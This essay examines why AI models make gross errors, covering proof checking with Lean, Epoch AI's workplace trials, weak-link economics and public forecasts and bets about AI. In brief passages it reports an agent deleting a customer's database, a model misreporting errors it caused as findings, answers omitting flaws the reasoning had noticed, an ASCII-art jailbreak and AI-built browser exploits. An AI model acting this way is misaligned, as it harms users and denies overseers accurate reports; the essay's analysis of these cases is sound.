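Earlier cases illustrate some of these. GPT-4o misread a picture it had drawn itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol did far better at the ARC-AGI-3 games once it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. Faulty tests are more common than one might expect. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited answers marked wrong on six physics benchmarks, and flaws in the benchmarks accounted for 63% of the audited cases.

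A tester should change one thing at a time, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans. The question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, for example, involves no picture and no spelling. If a chatbot recommends walking but agrees, when asked separately, that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, it has the relevant knowledge and did not apply it. If it answers correctly after reasoning for longer, too little effort is the likely cause of the error.

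The results can still be ambiguous, because extra reasoning may add something the model lacked as well as bring out something it already had. On *TempoBench*, models that wrote more than 20,000 tokens per problem began to try one possible cause after another. This works for small problems, and they solved 70% to 79% of the easiest tasks, but someone who understood the system would not have to search so blindly. Removing a cue is more informative than adding help. BERT's performance collapsed without the word "not", which showed that it had been relying on that word, whereas an improvement after a hint shows only that the hint was useful.

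Some errors have none of these causes. *RPCBench* (2026) tests whether models challenge faulty assumptions in requests for recommendations, which is close to what GPT-3 failed to do for Sally's cow. In 6,625 of 31,172 responses from seven reasoning models, the model's reasoning identified the faulty premise but its answer did not mention it. That is 27% of the responses whose reasoning identified the premise as faulty. A better understanding of the world would not help in those cases, because the model's reasoning had already identified the problem.

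### How people's mistakes differ

Part of the case that AI models lack understanding is that people don't make mistakes like theirs. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors cluster at the edge of what someone knows. A person who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing. People also make more errors when they are tired or distracted. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns, such as rotating casino dealers and writing on a patient's limb before surgery. Schneier and Sanders think that language models' errors are scattered across subjects, come with full confidence and have little to do with difficulty. For example, a model might be as likely to get a calculus problem wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats.

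Their essay contains no measurements, and other researchers' measurements only partly support it. The models that Zhou and colleagues tested did make fewer mistakes on easier questions. Those that Kim and colleagues tested often made the same errors as one another, so their errors are less random than they look. The findings of Rabanser and colleagues fit the essay's claim about confidence better.

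People also make some of the same strange errors as models. Schneier and Sanders note that a small change of wording can alter a model's answer, just as pollsters find it can alter a person's. Models guess well-known place names too often, perhaps as people do when they say the first thing that comes to mind. Other failures have no human counterpart. One group got a model to answer dangerous questions by spelling out words as pictures made of keyboard symbols, which would hardly weaken a person's judgement.

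An unhumanlike error does not by itself show that a system understands nothing. After certain strokes, people can write a sentence but then cannot read it. A healthy reader would find this as bizarre as GPT-4o's rhymes, but the ability to write is real. In such cases, we can't infer one ability from the other as we usually would. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that AI systems may have new modes of understanding, which belong in a larger "zoo" of related concepts. They mention AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures far better than people can, and ask whether it would still make sense to call correlations "spurious" if they gave a system abilities equivalent to understanding.

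That suggestion fits the evidence, but it is too easy to apply. If every success counts as a different kind of understanding, then saying that a system understands no longer helps predict what it will get wrong. Beckmann and Queloz draw a more useful contrast between people and language models. People also rely on shortcuts, but they can notice a bad one and override it, and they look for a few principles that cover many cases. A person who has grasped a principle can therefore be trusted with the next case. A language model may have the principle and still answer from a shortcut, and we can't tell which it used from its record of correct answers.

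### Errors with understanding, success without it

A system that understands a good deal can therefore still make errors, and the remedy may be to change what training rewards or how much the model checks before it answers.

Errors can also disappear without the system gaining understanding, as they nearly did for the orbit network. If users only give a system cases within the range it was trained on, they may never find out what it lacks. Engineers can also restrict the system to that range, as Waymo does by keeping its cars off the freeways.

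Missing understanding is the best explanation for an error when three conditions hold: the error persists despite more time, a clearer question and all the relevant facts; it appears when a case differs from what the system has met before; and the system also fails on related cases. KataGo's failure to handle rings fits this pattern, because it persisted at ten million visits per move and new kinds of ring kept working against it. GPT-5.2's wrong moves in Checkers Jumping don't fit, because the same model found the right ones once it looked eight moves ahead. For most of the odd answers that people post online, nobody has tried the variations needed to check for this pattern. Experts could find out how many fit by examining them one at a time, as in the physics audit.

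## Would persisting errors limit what AI can do?

Suppose even the best AI systems keep making gross errors at some low rate. How much this would hold AI back depends on the work. A mathematician who tries fifty approaches to a theorem needs only one to succeed. If each has a 10% chance, at least one will succeed 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰), so a system that usually fails can still be valuable. But a payroll office needs every payment to be right. If a system pays 500 people a month and gets each payment right 99% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of a month without a mistake, so it may be useless for payroll even though it rarely fails.

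But the mathematician has to be able to tell which approach worked. If that is cheap to find out, errors cost little.

### What a proof checker does

Suppose an AI system's attempts at a proof cost $10 each and are right 1% of the time, so it takes 100 attempts on average to get a correct one. If a computer can check each attempt for 10 cents, a correct proof costs about $1,010. If an expert has to spend $500 worth of time checking each attempt, a correct proof costs about $51,000.

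The check also has to be very accurate, because the system is wrong so often. Out of 10,000 such attempts, 100 are right and 9,900 are wrong. A checker that mistakenly accepts 1% of the wrong ones lets through 99, so about half of what it accepts is wrong. If it mistakenly accepts one wrong attempt in a million, about one accepted proof in 10,000 is wrong. Mathematics has an extremely reliable checker in Lean.

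A proof in Lean spells out how a theorem follows from axioms and earlier results. A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks every step against a fixed set of rules. The check doesn't depend on who wrote a step or how many bad ones they tried first, so mathematicians who use a proof written by an AI model have to trust the kernel but not the model.

This has let mathematicians accept proofs that nobody could have checked in the usual way. Lean accepted the code for the Riemann proof within hours, according to Linford's *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker* (2026). A draft in ordinary prose was more than 250,000 pages long. At 50 pages a day, a referee would need nearly 14 years to read it.

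On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem in computer science. The theorem implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate a certain quantity from a square table of numbers grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Aaronson reported that month in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that both proofs came with versions in Lean. Linford (2026) reported in *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research* that Anthropic posted its Lean version, which a Claude model wrote, before any mathematician had checked it.

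People still have to check that the theorem in Lean is the one they care about. A theorem about "every even prime number greater than 2" is true whatever it claims, because no such numbers exist. A badly chosen definition can have the same effect less obviously. Lean also lets users add their own axioms or mark a step as not yet proved. Readers have to look for these, though Lean can list them automatically.

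This takes little work for the Riemann hypothesis, because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. It is harder for the Yang–Mills problem, which asks for a rigorous version of the kind of theory physicists use for the strong nuclear force, and for a proof that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero. Much of the difficulty is in defining what a rigorous version would be. An OpenAI system proved this result too. According to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026), physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version by 12 November, but the company had not yet released the 1,147-page written proof.

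Lean also doesn't show which theorems are worth proving or why they are true. But it lets a system that makes gross errors produce results as certain as any in mathematics. Marcus objects, correctly, that most fields have nothing like Lean, and errors should matter most in those fields.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which has no automatic checker. In February 2026, one of its researchers, Anson Ho, tried to hand over tasks from his job. AI failed all of them, though he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported on a larger trial.

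In a test described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account, and roughly the background a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help. Its score was the share of criteria it met on the list that Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

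Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. Hong and colleagues call that a failure, because Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. A score of 65% is further from success than it sounds. If a hypothetical task had 20 required points and a model had a 65% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it would meet all of them about once in 5,500 attempts. To have an even chance of a faultless result, it would have to meet each point about 97% of the time. The points a model meets may also be the easy ones. In research design, models could suggest promising directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

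When nobody checks an AI's work, its mistakes can lead it to false conclusions. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget (the amount of text they could produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then treated these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own settings had caused them.

This looks like a gross error, since a careful researcher would check the settings after getting no answer from a fifth of the runs. But people make similar mistakes. Apple's researchers tested models on some Tower of Hanoi puzzles whose solutions were too long for the models to write out, and counted the results as failures of reasoning. In both cases the numbers were real but the conclusion was wrong, which would have been hard to spot from the conclusion alone.

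Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates this step in its daily work. That success rate is probably good enough for charts, because a person can quickly see whether one is acceptable, but it would be too low for payroll. Fable 5.1 had more trouble designing a graphic from many examples of Epoch's style. It crammed in too much information, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

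Removing tasks that models can do also makes the remaining test harder, so its average score will understate progress. Even so, scores rose in November, when Hong tested newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings.

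The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a particular problem for using models to check models' work, because a model that can't recognise better work can't identify when its own needs revision.

Few of these faults are gross errors, since competent people also make cluttered charts and miss the main point of a study. Without the gross errors, Epoch would still have to revise most of this work, so ordinary poor judgement may be limiting AI more than the mistakes that Marcus and Davis collect.

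AI research has the same difficulty. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement. This early test, which used a single comparison technique, suggests that agents can already run experiments by themselves but are much worse at finding something people would want to use.

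### One weak step

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory provides a general argument for why such weaknesses matter so much. He proposed it in 1993 and named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the theory, a product's value depends on every step of its production, so one badly done step can spoil the rest. In the simplest version, the chance of a good result is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step, *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ.

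Suppose a job has ten steps, and an AI system does each of nine steps well 99% of the time but the tenth only 50% of the time. It does the whole job well 46% of the time. Raising the nine good steps to 99.9% increases this to just 50%, whereas raising the weak step to 90% instead increases it to 82%. Benchmarks that measure the nine good steps could therefore show impressive progress while the value of the work hardly changed.

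This may help explain why the economic effects of AI remained muted even though GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic tasks from many occupations. Epoch AI noted this contrast in *How close is AI to taking my job*. Slow adoption is another possible reason, since companies can take years to change how they work even when a tool is good enough.

Freelance projects are closer to whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI gave agents projects such as product design, game development and data analysis, and had people compare the results with a paid professional's work. At first the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of the projects, according to Semafor's *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in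 Digital Labor Automation*. That is more than six times the earlier rate, but a client would still have rejected about five projects in six.

Whether such a system saves work depends on how long its output takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person *h* hours, checking the AI's version takes *c* hours, and the person has to redo a share *r* of the jobs from scratch. Using the AI then takes *c* + *rh* hours on average, so it saves time only if *c*/*h* is less than 1 − *r*. With 15.8% of projects acceptable, checking an eight-hour project has to take less than about 76 minutes. When only 2.5% were acceptable, it had to take less than 12 minutes. The real limits are less strict, because a person can often repair a bad draft faster than they could start again.

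The usual reply to the weak-link argument is that people will reorganise work around the checks. Suppose an agent does each of 50 steps correctly 95% of the time. If someone checks only the finished job and sends it back to the beginning after any mistake, the agent will perform about 650 steps on average before it gets everything right. If someone checks every step and sends back only the bad ones, it will perform about 53. Checking every step requires more frequent checks, but the agent does less than a tenth of the work even though it is no more reliable.

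Some companies are already trying to divide work this way. The freelance marketplace Upwork thinks the varied jobs on its site break down into roughly 500 to 1,000 recurring tasks. It has tested agents on real client jobs to find out which parts they can finish, according to People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You*. The article argues that the cost of getting the agents to finish is a more useful result than the number of jobs they completed.

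The reply is weakest on the time that checking takes. Dividing a job into checkable steps helps if a person can recognise a good result faster than they could produce it. This is true of a chart and usually of a short piece of code, but much less true of choosing which experiment to run, because judging the choice takes most of the knowledge needed to make it. Persistent errors would then leave people with the steps that are hardest to check. Semafor reported that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, expects people and AI working together to do better than either alone. That seems right as long as people are better at some of those steps, but Epoch's chart-making shows how AI can take over a step.

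### Dangerous without being reliable

Attackers on computer systems often have an easy way to check whether an attempt worked, as mathematicians do. Someone who wants to break into a web browser can practise on their own copy, where failures have almost no consequences, and keep trying until something works.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, the model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the weaknesses by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. Firefox has more than 200 million users, and anyone can download and run GLM 5.3.

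A model can fall short of an employee's standard at writing reports and still be formidable at breaking into networks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra met only 65% of Epoch's points for ordinary office work, but it completed all 12 tests in the hardest cyber range of the British government's AI Security Institute. The range tests whether AI can mount new kinds of attack on a well-defended corporate network. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 tests before an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed all 12, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

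An unreliable system's mistakes can also do harm, as when the Replit agent deleted a customer's database. People will give such a system more access if it is more useful on average, and a rare blunder can then do more damage.

Errors make some kinds of harm less likely. An AI system that tried to deceive its operators for months would probably give itself away, because even a low rate of noticeable slips adds up over hundreds of actions. This helps only if someone is watching closely enough to notice the slips, and it doesn't protect against an attack that has to succeed only once.

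Persistent errors are a poor reason to expect a low limit on what AI can do. They would restrict how much work people can give AI without checking the results. That matters a lot to employers, but much less to someone using AI to prove a theorem or break into a browser.

### Bets on the errors

Several public forecasts depend on whether the errors last. Alexander's question, *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs to*, is about whether Marcus will still be able to trip up a leading chatbot that year. It stood at 43% in October 2025, before GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model came out, so that figure is weak evidence of what informed people think now.

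Marcus has also made predictions for 2029, and Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* lets people bet on them. In March 2026 the odds on three of these were:

| Marcus's prediction for 2029 | Chance, March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs | 76% |
| Pure language models will still hallucinate | 67% |
| Pure language models will still make stupid errors | 50% |

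Together, the odds imply at least a 26% chance that stupid errors disappear but experts stay far ahead in many jobs. These traders evidently didn't think gross errors were the only thing holding AI back. The market was small, though, and its outcome could depend on the word "pure", since most leading systems now use tools and Marcus allows that other architectures may do better.

The most detailed wager is between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, lists ten tasks, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. At those stakes, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. Both men also promised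 to donate their amounts whoever wins, so the bet is mainly a public test of their views. They warned readers that the odds reflect Brundage's confidence, not Marcus's.

A panel of judges will decide whether each task is technically feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. A task can qualify even if nobody has built a product that does it. Some tailoring to each task is allowed, but ten completely separate systems would not count. The list leaves out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

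| Task | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and summarise it without inventing anything | Plausible, but a single invented scene could fail it |
| Answer questions about a new novel reliably | Plausible; forecasters in January 2025 gave it 99% by 2030 |
| Write newspaper-quality biographies without obvious fabrications | Uncertain, because models still fabricate |
| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Close, and perhaps already met |
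| Write persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases | Uncertain, because it depends on checking every citation |
| Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Probably not met |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little human help | Not met, in Marcus's view in September 2026 |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little human help | Probably not met |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little human help | Arguable |
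| Turn proofs from the literature into a form a computer can check | Close |

The evidence on games is strong, and it favours Brundage because the bet requires only the basics. GPT-6 Astra beat almost all the ARC-AGI-3 games when it had its usual memory, but scored 62.7% with the standard harness. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) treats that gap as part of the result. Mantell and Stewart report that Astra also won 98% of its runs at Slay the Spire, a card-based strategy game, on the basic difficulty setting. At the hardest setting it won 17%, compared with an estimated 85% for top human players. Because much has been written about that game, the researchers also tested Astra on its 2026 sequel, where it won 35% of runs at the hardest setting, against about 95% for top players. As recently as July, though, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI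 struggled to learn from experience at a complex board game.

Proofs also look promising for him. Linford's *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 produced a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. But the clarified terms require success on all 20 papers, drawn from different areas of mathematics, so one proof is not enough. The papers may rely only on results already in formal libraries or covered by a limited amount of extra reading.

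Bug-free code is further off. In September 2026 the best system, Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of the tasks in Specific Labs' *Real-SWE Benchmark* (2026), which uses private code from real companies. The benchmark has only ten tasks, and changing a company's existing software is different from writing a new program. Still, a system that fails most of these tasks probably can't reliably write 10,000 lines of code without a bug.

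The Nobel item will be the hardest to judge. The Riemann and Yang–Mills proofs are important enough, but a judge could argue that they are mathematics rather than science. Alpöge also guided the Riemann proof over months, which is more than "little" human involvement.

Six of the ten tasks include an explicit standard for errors, such as inventing no cases or succeeding on every paper. If Brundage loses the two items on books and screenplays, he has to win all the others, including those six. Even if he had a 90% chance on each of the remaining eight, and they were independent, he would have a 43% chance of winning the bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. That forecast is nearly two years old, but the terms still seem to favour Marcus.

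In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) wrote in September that machines still struggled with "a zillion things" that smart people can usually do. His first example was not making things up. He was responding to Elon Musk's prediction on 31 August that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Musk had also predicted in April 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any one human by about the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars on each prediction, but Musk didn't respond to either offer.

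### What the AGI forecasts assume

Two founders of Google DeepMind are also more optimistic than Marcus. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (October 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. One test he has proposed for AGI is whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reported that Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at more than 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

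A 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, put the chance of AGI by 2027 at only 25%, but it defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. The definitions differ so much that these forecasters may disagree less than you would think from their numbers. Mollick, who calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, excludes most jobs from his definition because using a computer is just one part of them.

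Persistent gross errors would affect these forecasts differently. Legg has used "minimal AGI" to mean a system that can do the mental tasks people can typically do, so on a strict reading, a system that still failed at some of them would not qualify. Hassabis's relativity test requires only one success, so a system could pass even if it also proposed a thousand absurd theories, as long as someone recognised the right one.

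Legg and Brundage have the same deadline, the end of 2027. Even if minimal AGI arrives by then, Brundage could still lose his bet, because it includes tasks most people can't do, such as writing a Pulitzer-calibre book or 10,000 lines of faultless code.
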